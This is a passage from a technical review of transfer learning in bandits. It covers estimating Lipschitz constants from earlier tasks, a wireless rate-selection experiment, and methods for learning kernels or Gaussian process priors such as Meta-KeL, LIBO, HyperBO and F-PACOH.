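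A learner can explore some tasks less than others. *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2015) studies a series of MDPs drawn from a finite but unknown set. At the start of each task, the learner decides whether to explore it fully or rely on the models it has already found. It could fully explore an initial block of tasks, but the right length of that block depends on how rare the rarest model is. The paper's alternative is to explore task t fully with probability 1/√t, which on average means about 19 of the first 100 tasks and 199 of the first 10,000.

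The extra loss then grows like the square root of the number of tasks, even if an adversary chooses their order, and Brunskill and Li prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in general. They also simulated 80 tasks in which a robot helps people of four types to paint a box, with the rarest type making up 7% of tasks. The average reward per task was 18,801 with the decaying schedule and 18,543 with exploring first, a small but statistically significant difference.

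The same schedule could supply data for estimating L. The learner would compute slopes only from the tasks it had explored fully, and M would be the number of those tasks. Because the learner decides whether to explore before seeing any of a task's rewards, it wouldn't favour tasks that happened to look steep or flat.

### Will the new task obey the same constant?

Even if the learner estimates the L of the earlier tasks accurately, the guarantee also assumes that the new task obeys it. We can calculate how often that assumption would fail if the new task were another task of the same kind, though Park and colleagues don't do so.

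It needs only exchangeability, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define as the property that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution have this property, but so do some sequences whose members depend on each other. Suppose the true steepest slopes of the M earlier tasks and the new one are exchangeable and no two are equal. The new slope is then equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1. It exceeds the k-th largest of the earlier slopes exactly when it is among the k largest overall, so

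P(new slope > k-th largest earlier slope) = k/(M + 1).

With M = 50 and β = 0.1, k is 5 and the probability is 5/51, or about 10%. This is before adding the margin, and it assumes the learner knows the earlier slopes exactly. The probability can be lower if some slopes are equal, and it is zero if every task has the same constant.

In the seven-task example, the learner uses the second-largest slope, which has a 2/8, or 25%, probability of being too low for a new task. Even the largest slope would be too low with probability 1/8. The theorem limits the probability of misjudging the old L to 2 in 100,000, but an accurate estimate of the old L can still be too low for the new task. To reduce the probability that the largest slope is too low, 1/(M + 1), to 1/100,000, the learner would need 99,999 earlier tasks.

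How much the margin helps depends on the slopes above the k-th largest. If the slopes are evenly spread between 0 and some maximum, a margin of a tenth of that maximum lowers the probability that the new task's slope exceeds the estimate from 9.8% to 1.5% in the 50-task example. But suppose 95% of tasks have slopes close to 2 and the other 5% have slopes close to 4. A history of 50 tasks usually contains fewer than five steep ones, so the fifth-largest slope is usually about 2. A margin of 0.2 then makes almost no difference, and the new task's slope exceeds the estimate about 4.5% of the time.

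The learnability condition excludes this second case unless α is small or ε_α is large. If only two of the 50 earlier tasks are steep, either α is at most 0.04 or ε_α has to be about 2, which requires a margin of more than 2. A larger β protects better against noise but discards more of the tasks that really are steep. When the learner has explored the earlier tasks thoroughly, noise is a smaller danger than discarding steep tasks, so it is safer to take the largest slope plus a margin.

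In the six-arm problem, a chance of getting stuck above about 1 in 120 was too high. Not every underestimate leaves the learner stuck, but with fewer than 120 earlier tasks, exchangeability alone can't guarantee that the chance of an underestimate is that low, even if the learner uses the largest slope from those tasks.

The tasks may not be exchangeable, since their order often matters. In Brunskill and Li's small grid-world example, an adversary withholds one of four MDPs until the learner has finished its initial exploration. A policy learned earlier still earns a fairly good reward in that MDP, so a learner that has stopped exploring may not discover that a better one exists. Similarly, a wireless channel could become rougher over the day as a building fills with people, so slopes measured in the morning would underestimate those in the afternoon.

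*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2022) handles such drift in prediction problems with weighted quantiles, which can count recent observations more heavily than old ones. A learner could weight its earlier slopes the same way and estimate L as the slope above which a share β of the total weight lies. The estimate would then follow a gradual change in L more closely, but it would rely on fewer tasks. If the last ten tasks carried nearly all the weight, even the largest of their slopes would be too low for roughly one new task in eleven, before accounting for the remaining drift.

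## How well does the method work in experiments, and what if distances between actions are unknown?

Park and colleagues tested their estimator on three series of tasks. The first two are synthetic, and the third uses measurements from a wireless link. In each series, learners ran the same algorithm, π(L′), with different values of L′, including the true constant and infinity, which imposes no structure.

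| | Hidden best arm | Two clusters | Wireless link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Tasks | 100 | 50 | 250 to 300 |
| Rounds per task | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 200 | 0.02 | set by the recordings |
| Margin added to the quantile | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The paper plots the regrets but gives no table of values, so the results are better evidence for how the learners rank than for the size of any reduction in regret.

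None of the three series meets the conditions of the theorem, so the experiments show how the estimator behaves when its guarantee doesn't apply. With β = 0.3 and a margin of 0.002, the theorem requires at least six million plays of each arm in every task of the two-cluster series, but each task has only 100,000 rounds. The hidden-arm series would need billions of plays.

### A hidden best arm

The first series extends the six-arm problem to 100 tasks. In each task, all six means go up by the same random amount, between 0 and 0.7995, so the constant is always exactly 200.

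The learners that used earlier tasks estimated L with either the largest slope so far, a quantile with β = 0.1 or 0.3, or the heuristic that tunes β automatically. All their estimates stayed close to 200, and their total regrets were similar and far below that of the learner that re-estimated L during each task.

This series is easy for the estimator because all the earlier tasks are equally steep, so almost any choice of β would work. It also can't show a benefit from transfer, since even the oracle does no better on this problem than a learner without structure.

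### Two clusters of similar arms

In the second series of experiments, the learner can benefit from transfer. The arms form two clusters of four, and all arms in a cluster have the same mean. Neighbouring arms in a cluster are 1 apart, and the clusters are 10 apart. The first cluster's mean is random, and the second cluster's mean differs from it by at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

Suppose the clusters have means of 0.6 and 0.5. Without structure, the learner must rule out each of the four worse arms separately, and the linear program gives a regret of 19.6·log T. With L = 0.02, samples of one arm also help rule out its neighbours, and the coefficient falls to 8.7. If the learner assumes L = 0.04, the coefficient is 12.8, and from L = 0.1 upwards the structure no longer reduces it.

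The largest estimated slope rose as tasks accumulated, and some tasks gave slopes between 0.175 and 0.2, about nine times the true constant or more. The learner that used the maximum therefore had nearly as much regret as the learner without structure. The quantile with β = 0.1 removed some of the extreme slopes but was still too high. A larger β reduced regret further, and the automatic heuristic also gave a stable estimate and low regret. All the learners that used earlier tasks had regret between that of the oracle and that of the learner without structure.

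Most of the error comes from pairs of arms in the same cluster, where the true slope is zero. In the example with means of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner without structure plays each worse arm about 560 times in 100,000 rounds. The difference between the average rewards of two worse arms then has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Because the arms are only 1 apart, noise alone often produces an estimated slope above 0.02.

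This noise also hides a problem with setting β = 0.3. If the learner knew all the earlier means exactly, the slope at that quantile would be about 0.013, because few tasks come close to the maximum difference between clusters. Adding the margin of 0.002 gives 0.015, a quarter below the true constant. More thorough exploration of the earlier tasks would therefore have made this estimate too low.

In the cluster series, a correct estimate of L helps the learner, but an estimate slightly below L would do little harm, because the neighbouring arms that the learner treats as alike really are alike. The hidden-arm series tests the harm done by a low estimate, but a correct one brings no benefit there. A convincing test would need tasks in which a correct estimate helps and a low one does harm.

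In the 2021 conference version, Park and colleagues ran a different series of 400 tasks, each with 10,000 rounds. It had six arms, five of them spaced 0.05 apart, and a true constant of 5. The maximum again drifted upwards, while the quantile estimates settled after about 30 tasks. Setting β = 0.3 gave an accurate estimate and lower regret, but β = 0.5 risked an estimate below L. Park and colleagues could recognise the best setting because they knew the true constant, which a learner would not know.

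### Who collected the earlier data?

In the cluster series, every learner received the same list of past slopes, which came from a separate run of π(∞), the version without structure. The 2021 series did the same, as did the wireless series for its estimates. A learner that used this list benefited from π(∞)'s exploration, but the regret from that exploration was not added to its own.

A real learner would have to collect its own data. If it ran π(∞) in every task, it would have good data but no savings. If it used its estimate of L, it would explore less, and the next estimate would be noisier. In the example with means of 0.6 and 0.5, the oracle plays the two inner arms of the worse cluster about 100 times each instead of 560. Their averages would be more than twice as noisy, which would tend to raise the next estimate of L and reduce the savings. In other problems, less exploration could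 instead cause the learner to miss a steep slope. The published comparisons don't show which effect would dominate over a long series.

### A separate limit for each pair of arms

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the distances between arms, but often there is no obvious distance, as with two headlines or two medical treatments. Park and colleagues handle this case by estimating the largest possible difference in mean reward between each pair of arms. They use this estimate as the distance and fix L at 1, so the learner never has to place the arms in a space.

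For each pair i and j, the learner computes the difference between their average rewards in every earlier task, takes the ⌈βM⌉-th largest, and adds a margin:

d̂(i,j) = (⌈βM⌉-th largest value of |θ̂_m(i) − θ̂_m(j)| over the M tasks) + ε_β.

This is the earlier estimator applied to one pair at a time, with differences in place of slopes. With eight arms there are 28 limits to estimate. The margins are now amounts of reward, so the smallest distance Δx drops out of the formulas. Writing ε′ for ε_β − ε_α as before, the conditions are

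τ ≥ (4/ε′²)·(log 4 + 1/min{β, α − β}) and

τM ≥ 4·log(KT)/(ε′²·min{β, α − β}).

(The printed theorem omits the 4 in the second condition, but the proof requires it.) If the conditions hold, the regret for large T is at most (1 + λ)·C·log T, where C is the value of the linear program with every distance increased by 2ε_β − ε_α.

Estimating many limits takes few more samples than estimating one constant because the pairs share their data. A play of arm 3, for example, helps to estimate the limit for every pair that includes arm 3. But more estimates can be wrong, so each must have an error probability of about 1/(KT) to keep the total probability of an error near 1/T. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of KT.

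In the earlier example with 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, a slope error of 1 across a distance of 0.1 corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the reward difference. At that precision, the required τM rises from about 23,000 to 29,000. The algorithm uses all pairs of arms, but the proof counts only those that include one fixed arm. Counting all the pairs replaces log(KT) with at most log(K²T), which gives a required τM of about 35,000. The minimum number of plays per task falls from 3,500 to about 2,600, because each limit depends on only two averages. Park and colleagues also prove that any reliable estimator needs τM to grow at least like log T, so their method is within a factor of order log(KT)/log T of the best possible.

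The learnability condition becomes much stricter, though. Every pair of arms must have a reward difference close to its own maximum in at least a share α of the tasks, whereas before, a steep slope between any two arms made a task useful. If two arms usually give similar rewards but differ sharply in one task out of 50, the quantile discards that task and the learner treats the arms as more alike than they are.

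A new task can also break more limits. With 250 exchangeable earlier tasks and β = 0.1, it has about a 10% chance of breaking the limit for any given pair of arms before the margin is added, and with eight arms the learner relies on the limits for 28 pairs at once.

In return, a separate limit for each pair of actions gives the learner a stronger assumption. A single constant L has to be high enough for the steepest pair, so it allows other pairs to differ by more than they ever have. If the separate limits are exact, each is at most L times the known distance between the two actions, and the regret coefficient can't be higher than with L.

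Suppose a long history contains many copies of tasks A and B, and the new task is another copy of B. Arms 4 and 5 differ by at most 0.20 in either task, whereas L = 1.5 allows a difference of 0.60. Arms 3 and 5 differ by at most 0.25, but L allows any difference. With the separate limits, the coefficient of log T is 3.26, compared with 3.67 for the correct constant and 4.36 for no structure.

### Eight rates on a wireless link

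The wireless series uses these learned distances. Its data come from the test-bed of Combes and colleagues, who connected two 802.11g devices and recorded the throughput at eight rates (6, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36, 48 and 54 megabits per second). For the changing channel, they moved the receiver at walking pace.

Park and colleagues slid a five-second window along this recording and treated each position as a task, with one decision per millisecond. The experiment used the average success rates in each window as the arms' true success probabilities and drew simulated packets from them. The plots cover about 300 seconds and 300 tasks, so successive windows must overlap heavily. The recording contains only about 60 separate five-second stretches, all from one walk.

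The experiments compared two ways of describing the rates. One placed each rate at a position proportional to its speed and estimated a single constant L, while the other estimated a separate limit for every pair of rates. Both used β = 0.1 or 0.3 with a margin of 0.05, and were also compared with versions given the true constant or the true pairwise limits. Estimating pairwise limits led to lower regret than using fixed positions. With well-chosen settings, each approach performed almost as well as the version given its true parameters.

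Combes and colleagues simulated three kinds of channel using made-up success probabilities, which help to explain the result. In the "steep" channel, the success probability falls from 0.90 at 24 megabits per second to 0.10 at 36, while the "gradual" and "lossy" channels have no such sharp drop. The table shows the largest difference in success probability between neighbouring rates across the three channels, next to the difference that a single L would have to allow.

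| Neighbouring rates | Largest difference in success probability | Difference allowed by a single L |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 9 and 12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 and 18 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 18 and 24 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 24 and 36 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 36 and 48 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 48 and 54 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The sharp change between rates 24 and 36 sets L for the whole range. Because 36 and 48 are just as far apart, the learner has to allow for an equally sharp change there, although none of the channels has one. Separate limits for each pair allow a large difference only where one occurs.

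The comparison may still make the learned distances look better than they are. Park and colleagues call the fixed placement arbitrary, and an engineer who knew about the cliff could place 24 and 36 further apart. The two margins also aren't equivalent. If the positions are the rates themselves, adding 0.05 to L allows an extra difference of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 between 24 and 36, whereas adding 0.05 to a learned distance allows only an extra 0.05. This mismatch doesn't affect the versions with the true parameters, which need no margin.

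The choice of which quantity to treat as smooth also mattered. The paper assumes that the success probability is smooth, and mentions that assuming smooth throughput instead brought no significant gain.

A more important omission is a comparison with ORS (Optimal Rate Sampling), an algorithm that needs no transfer. Combes and colleagues had already designed it for throughput that rises to a single peak. It tests only the rate that currently looks best and its immediate neighbours. In their gradual channel, where 18 megabits per second is best, a learner without structure must keep checking five other rates. A learner that assumes a single peak checks only 12 and 24, which lowers the coefficient of log T by about 60%. On the test-bed recordings, a sliding-window version of ORS for 802.11 links had throughput close to that of an oracle that always used the best rate. Without ORS in the experiment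 by Park and colleagues, we can't tell whether learned distances would help an engineer who already knows about the peak.

### Later work

A search found no later paper that tests this estimator on new data, extends it or criticises it. Research on transfer in bandits has continued with other methods and settings. Prevost and colleagues (2025) compared their method with AST-UCB, an algorithm that reuses old reward samples, and not with a learner that transfers smoothness. Their 2026 paper doesn't mention Park and colleagues in its review of related work. *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Cai, Cai and Li, 2022) also starts from data from earlier bandit problems, but its rewards vary with the context and its learner doesn't choose from a continuum of actions.

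Park and colleagues name continuous actions as a direction for future work. Their requirement on τ grows as 1/Δx², so the number of plays rises quickly as the grid gets finer. If we allow an error of 1 in the slope and keep α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, ten bins on the unit interval need about 3,200 plays each. A hundred bins need about 412,000 each, or 41 million rounds per task. A coarse grid is practical but can miss a steep slope inside a bin, a problem it shares with the two-phase method of Bubeck and colleagues.

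*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) studies continuous actions with unknown smoothness and extends the problem to rewards that also depend on a context. It divides the action range into equal intervals and works within a single task, where Hadiji's trade-off between smooth and rough functions applies. For very large action sets, *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) transfers a small subset of actions, computed in advance, that should contain a good choice for most tasks from the same distribution. A new task then starts with fewer actions and needs no smoothness constant.

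Work on setting an algorithm's tuning parameters from past tasks could help with the margins, which were chosen by hand. Sharma and Suggala (2025), in *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits*, prove that no method can match the best setting on every problem by using the new task alone, even for the amount of exploration in a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm. They instead pick the setting that performs best on average over a sample of earlier tasks, and they bound how many tasks and how many plays per task this takes.

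One could choose β and the margin ε_β in the same way, by their effect on regret rather than how closely the estimate matches L. Sharma and Suggala didn't apply their method to Lipschitz constants, and rare failures would make that difficult. In the single-task version of the six-arm problem, the running estimate stayed far too low in only 6 of 100 runs. A choice of β and ε_β with a similar failure rate would have about a 54% chance of looking safe in a ten-task trial because no failures occurred.

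## Can a kernel or a Gaussian process prior be learned from earlier tasks?

A kernel is a richer structural parameter than a Lipschitz constant L, which only limits how much the rewards of two actions may differ. The kernel is a function k(x, x′) that describes how strongly the rewards of actions x and x′ are related, and it can link distant actions as well as neighbouring ones. The user normally has to supply the kernel, as with L, but a learner can also estimate it from earlier tasks. Much of the work on this concerns Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. For example, the input may be a machine-learning model's settings and the output its accuracy.

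### How a kernel guides exploration

A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the two actions. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between the actions' values falls as d increases.

A Gaussian process (GP) turns a kernel into a probability distribution over reward functions. Under this distribution, the rewards of any finite set of actions are jointly normal, and the kernel gives their covariances. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the learner has observed rewards y at t actions, with noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values among those actions, and k_x the vector of kernel values between them and another action x. The learner's prediction for x and the variance of that prediction are then

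μ(x) = k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

u²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x.

The learner uses the confidence interval μ(x) ± ν·u(x), where a larger ν widens the interval and raises the confidence level. GP-UCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, plays the action whose interval has the highest upper bound.

With the squared exponential kernel, the uncertainty u starts at 1 everywhere. If the length scale ℓ is 0.5, one noise-free observation lowers u to 0.38 at an action 0.2 away. If ℓ is 0.1, the same observation lowers it only to 0.99, so the learner has to try that action as well.

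Each kernel also defines a class of reward functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm ‖f‖ that measures how complicated a function is by the standard of that kernel. The usual guarantees for the confidence intervals assume that the reward function belongs to this class and has a norm of at most B. Every such function satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B·√(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

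This is a Lipschitz condition with constant B, in which the kernel supplies the distance.

The class can be too small or too large, just as L can be too low or too high. Kassraie, Rothfuss and Krause (2022) describe this dilemma in *Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making*. If the class is too small, the true function may lie outside it, and the learner may become overconfident and settle on a poor action. The paper cites a result that regret can then grow linearly. If the class is too large, the intervals narrow slowly and the learner wastes samples.

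### Meta-KeL: choosing kernels from a list

Their method, Meta-KeL (Meta-Kernel Learning), starts from a list of p candidate kernels. It assumes that the true kernel is a weighted sum of a few of them, with unknown weights. Each candidate j has a finite set of features φ_j(x), so the reward function of task s is

f_s(x) = Σ_j φ_j(x)ᵀβ_s^(j).

The candidates might be polynomials of different degrees, for example, with every task mixing the same five in different proportions.

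Given n samples from each of M earlier tasks, the learner chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/(Mn))·Σ_s Σ_i (y_{s,i} − f_s(x_{s,i}))² + λ·Σ_j ‖β^(j)‖.

β^(j) contains the coefficients of candidate j from all M tasks, and ‖β^(j)‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Fitting the coefficients this way is a standard regression method called the group Lasso. In the learned kernel, the weight of candidate j is proportional to ‖β^(j)‖.

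The penalty can remove candidates entirely as well as shrink them. If the features are uncorrelated in the data and have an average square of 1, it lowers each combined norm by λM/2 and sets smaller ones to zero. With M = 50 and λ = 0.03, the cutoff is 0.75. A candidate with a coefficient of 0.2 in all 50 tasks has a combined norm of 1.41, so it remains. So does a candidate with a coefficient of 1.41 in one task and 0 in the other 49, although the quantile estimator for L would ignore structure that appeared in so few tasks.

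Kassraie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned class contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The list of candidates must include every kernel in use, and each kernel in use must have a combined norm of at least some c > 0, or the learner couldn't distinguish it from noise. The sampled actions must also be varied enough for the learner to tell the candidates apart. Kassraie and colleagues measure this variety with κ, where κ² is the smallest mean squared change in the predictions that a unit change in the coefficients of a few candidates can cause. The proof doesn't require the tasks to be independent draws from one distribution, nor does it restrict how the earlier learner chose its actions.

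The error of the estimate must also be small compared with c. If q candidates are in use and none has more than D features, the bound on this error is

ε = (32σq/(κ²√(Mn)))·√(1 + (2/M)·(log(2p/δ) + √(M·D·log(2p/δ)))).

The confidence intervals built with the learned kernel hold simultaneously for every action and round if ν is B·(1 + ε/(2c)) plus a term that grows roughly like σ√(d̂·log t), where d̂ is the number of features in the selected kernels. For an oracle that knows the kernel, ε is zero and d̂ is the true number of features.

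Kassraie and colleagues conclude that the error shrinks like 1/√(Mn), so it falls with more tasks as well as more samples per task. But this requires κ to stay fixed as M grows. They scale the candidates so that no feature exceeds 1, so κ² is at most 1/M by definition, which makes ε at least of order √(M/n). The combined norm c can also grow like √M if all the tasks use the same kernels. The ratio ε/c, which determines how much wider the intervals are, is then of order 1/√n. Extra tasks help mainly through the last factor in the formula, which accounts for searching among p candidates. With p = 20, D = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor falls from 4.2 for one task to 1.4 for 50 tasks, and it can't fall below 1.

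Removing unnecessary candidate kernels can still bring a large benefit. If only 5 of 20 one-feature candidates are in use, Kassraie and colleagues' regret bound for GP-UCB is 80 times lower with those five than with an average of all 20. This comparison assumes that the norm of the reward function grows 20-fold under the averaged kernel, but it can grow by a factor of at most √20. Correcting this reduces the difference between the bounds to a factor of about 18.

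Kassraie and colleagues tested this case in simulations with 20 Legendre polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1. The earlier data had 50 tasks with 50 samples each, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. After four observations in a new task, the learned kernel gave intervals that contained the true rewards as often as they should and were nearly as narrow as the oracle's. The average of all 20 kernels gave needlessly wide intervals. Over 100 simulated problems, GP-UCB with the learned kernel had regret close to the oracle's, while GP-UCB with the average kernel found the optimum more slowly. Regret after 100 rounds moved closer to the oracle's as the number of earlier tasks increased to 1,000.

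They also tuned the two settings of GLMNET, a program for fitting regression models, using results from 38 classification datasets, 25 as earlier tasks and the rest as new ones. The candidate features were 500 random cosine waves. The squared exponential kernel took about 50 evaluations to find a good setting, and the learned kernel took fewer.

### LIBO: learning the kernel while solving tasks

Meta-KeL does not specify who collects the earlier data. *Lifelong Bandit Optimization* (Schur, Kassraie and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must collect this data itself while trying to earn rewards in every task. Its algorithm, LIBO (Lifelong Bandit Optimizer), handles task s of n rounds as follows.

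1. For about √n/s^(1/4) rounds, the learner plays actions chosen uniformly at random.
2. For the remaining rounds, it runs an ordinary kernel-based algorithm such as GP-UCB with its latest kernel. In the first task, this kernel is the average of all p candidates.
3. After the task, it applies the group Lasso to the random rounds from all tasks so far. It keeps the candidates whose combined norm exceeds ω√s, where the user chooses ω, and averages them to form the next kernel.

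If n = 400, the learner plays 20 random rounds in task 1, 10 in task 16 and 5 in task 256. Over the first 256 tasks, it plays about 1,700 random rounds, or 1.7% of the total. Playing 20 in every task would make that 5%. LIBO explores a little in every task, whereas Brunskill and Li's schedule, described earlier, fully explores a shrinking share of tasks.

The formula rarely gives a whole number, so Schur and colleagues carry the fraction over to the next task. For n = 400, it gives 16.82 random rounds in task 2 and 15.20 in task 3. The learner plays 16 in task 2 and adds the leftover 0.82 to task 3, which makes 16.02, so it plays 16 there too.

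The random rounds are necessary because GP-UCB soon concentrates on a few good actions, and samples of similar actions aren't enough to identify the kernels in use. Schur and colleagues prove that uniformly random actions are varied enough, with high probability, if the candidate kernels' features are uncorrelated over the whole range of actions.

Under conditions similar to Meta-KeL's, LIBO also provably selects exactly the kernels in use eventually, whereas Meta-KeL's guarantee allows extra ones. This stronger guarantee requires the combined norm of each kernel in use to be at least c√M, so a kernel that matters in only one task out of many doesn't qualify.

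If every reward function has a norm of at most B, the total regret over M tasks exceeds that of an oracle that knows the kernel by at most order

B·M^(3/4)·√n + B·(nM)^(1/3)·(log(Mp/δ))^(3/4).

The first term is the regret from the random rounds, each of which adds at most 2B. The second covers early tasks in which the learner may still have the wrong kernel and incur linear regret. Both terms grow more slowly than M, so the extra regret per task shrinks as M grows. The number of candidates p appears only inside a logarithm, so a long list of candidates adds little regret.

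Schur and colleagues describe LIBO as matching the oracle in the limit of many tasks. But their proof requires the average number of random rounds per task to stay above a fixed threshold, and the schedule lowers this average towards zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to arbitrarily long series of tasks unless n also grows.

The threshold is also high. With the values used in the simulations (5 of 50 cosine waves in use, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and c = 0.5), the theorem on selecting the right kernels requires more than 16,000 random samples per task. The simulated tasks lasted 100 rounds each, with 10 random rounds in the first task and about 5 in the twentieth.

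LIBO still worked well in these simulations. In the first task it had about the same regret as GP-UCB with all 50 candidates, and in later tasks its regret became almost indistinguishable from the oracle's. Data from 30 earlier tasks, with only 10 samples each, was enough to estimate a kernel that gave regret close to the oracle's. When tuning GLMNET, where the candidates were 100 two-dimensional cosine waves, LIBO also had lower total regret than using all the candidates. The true kernel for GLMNET tuning is unknown, so Schur and colleagues couldn't compare LIBO with an oracle.

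A second version, F-LIBO, is for tasks that belong to different users who don't want to share their data. Each user runs the group Lasso alone and reports only the kernels it selects, and a central server keeps the kernels that enough users report. Every user must play √n random rounds, so the extra regret per task never disappears.

### Learning the mean as well

The covariances of a GP prior encode the structural assumptions. The prior can also include a mean function, which gives the expected reward of each action before the new task begins. Learning the mean transfers knowledge of which actions tend to be good, so it resembles transferring a starting policy.

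Suppose half of the earlier tasks looked like task A from the first section and half looked like task B. Arm 1 did well in task A and badly in task B, and arm 4 did the reverse. Their average rewards, 0.50 and 0.55, are too close to help much in choosing between them. But their rewards have a correlation of −1 across tasks, which a Lipschitz constant can't express. If arm 1 does badly in a new task, the learner can infer that arm 4 is good.

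Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, estimate the prior in this direct way. They assume that the old and new reward functions are all independent draws from one unknown GP. With finitely many actions, the learner computes each action's average reward over the M earlier tasks and the sample covariance between the rewards of each pair of actions. This requires an observation of every action in every earlier task, although the learner can fill in some missing entries if the table of rewards has a simple enough structure. The learner doesn't need distances between actions or a list of candidate kernels.

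Using the estimated covariances as if they were exact makes the learner overconfident. With M earlier tasks and t observations in the new task, the computed variance is on average only (M − t − 1)/(M − 1) of what it should be. With 122 earlier tasks and 100 observations, it is too small by a factor of almost six. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling correct the variance by multiplying it by the inverse of that ratio.

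Their guarantee requires the number of earlier tasks, M, to be at least T + 2 + 4·log(6/δ), where T is the number of evaluations. For 100 evaluations at 95% confidence, that is 122 tasks. Under this condition, simple regret, measured here for the best action tried, falls to a level proportional to the noise. They prove a similar result for a continuous range of actions, assuming the learner knows the features in advance.

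In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to choose among 162 ways of grasping a box in a cluttered space. The researchers had data from 1,800 earlier arrangements of obstacles. With 1% of these data, the learned prior did no better than another transfer method, but with more data it clearly outperformed both that method and a standard GP. In a harder problem that also involved placing the object, the standard GP did worse than random search. Its squared exponential kernel assumed that similar positions and angles give similar results, but a small move can cause a collision.

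### HyperBO: pre-training on past tuning runs

Data from earlier tasks seldom cover every action. *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) introduced HyperBO, which represents the mean and kernel with a small neural network and can therefore learn from tasks that tested different inputs. It also assumes that the functions in all tasks come from one Gaussian process.

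HyperBO can fit the prior in two ways. The first maximises the probability that the prior assigns to the earlier data, and works with any set of inputs. The second requires inputs that several tasks share. It computes the sample mean and covariance of the rewards at those inputs, then makes the prior match them as closely as possible. The learner keeps the prior fixed during the new task and uses new observations only to update its predictions.

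They don't refit the kernel to the new data, and an example shows why. They fitted one GP to three observations of a new function and pre-trained another on three earlier functions, with 200 points from each. On an error measure where lower is better, the first GP scored 2.4 on the three observations and the pre-trained one scored 3.1. On 200 points of the new function, the first scored 1,133 and the pre-trained one scored −245. The first GP had fitted the three observations well but learned the wrong general shape.

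To test HyperBO, Wang, Dahl and colleagues built a dataset called PD1 from 24 tuning tasks, each a combination of a neural network, a dataset and a batch size. The learner tunes four settings that control the learning rate and momentum. Collecting about 50,000 results took roughly 12,000 machine-days. For each test, they excluded all earlier tasks that used the same dataset as the test task, which left at most 18. On average, HyperBO needed at most a third as many evaluations as the best alternative to reach the same result. The table shows the validation error (in per cent) of the best settings found in 100 evaluations, for five of the 23 test tasks.

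| Task (batch size) | GP with hand-tuned settings, no transfer | HyperBO, maximum probability | HyperBO, matched covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (2048) | 20.78 | 21.22 | 20.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (2048) | 3.42 | 3.49 | 3.35 |
| ImageNet (512) | 22.71 | 22.71 | 22.78 |
| SVHN (256) | 3.72 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one of three networks (256) | 6.72 | 6.28 | 6.26 |

The final differences are mostly small, so the main benefit of transfer is fewer evaluations. That GP is also a strong baseline, because experts had tuned it by hand on 24 standard test functions, which is itself a form of transfer. With only four data points per earlier task, all the transfer methods did worse than this GP. The covariance-matching version overtook it at about 100 points per task, and the other version at about 200.

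HyperBO's regret guarantee assumes finitely many inputs, complete data for each earlier task, and more earlier tasks than evaluations. For 100 evaluations at 95% confidence, it requires 122 earlier tasks, far more than the 18 in the experiment. Wang, Dahl and colleagues suggest that a few functions can be enough if the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs. Different regions of one function then provide separate evidence about the kernel.

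### Overconfident priors and F-PACOH

A flexible prior fitted to a few tasks can overfit them. Its confidence intervals may then be too narrow where those tasks provided no data. If the best action's true value lies above its interval, the learner may never try that action, just as when L′ is too low.

Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, found this problem in an earlier method called PACOH. It discourages extreme values of the neural network's parameters, but this gives little control over the confidence intervals the network produces. Their remedy, F-PACOH, penalises the intervals more directly. During training, it compares the learned prior with a plain GP that has a mean of zero and a short length scale. It does so at points from the earlier tasks and at random points across the whole range of actions. The training objective adds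 two terms for each earlier task:

(average misfit to the data) + (1/√M + 1/(Mn))·KL(learned prior‖plain GP).

The KL divergence measures how far the learned prior departs from the plain GP at these points. Its weight is 0.33 with 10 tasks of 10 observations and 0.10 with 100 tasks. The learned prior can depart from the plain GP where the earlier tasks contain plenty of data. Elsewhere it stays close to the plain GP, which is a cautious default, like a high L′, because its short length scale makes the learner explore more.

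In a one-dimensional test with 10 earlier tasks of 10 observations each, PACOH's intervals contained the true values far less often than they should have. A plain GP's intervals were too wide, and F-PACOH's were about right at every confidence level.

Rothfuss and colleagues then compared eight methods on three simulated functions and three machine-learning programs, including GLMNET. Most of the learned priors found fairly good settings quickly but then stopped improving. F-PACOH was also quick but kept improving, and it ended with the lowest regret in all six cases. In a series of 10 tasks with 20 evaluations each, where every method had to collect its own data, only F-PACOH improved significantly with experience.

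F-PACOH doesn't need a list of candidate kernels, but unlike Meta-KeL, it has no proof that its confidence intervals contain the true function. Rothfuss and colleagues don't expect it to work well with more than about 50 input dimensions, because random points then cover too little of the space.

### Newer work: warped functions and pre-trained transformers

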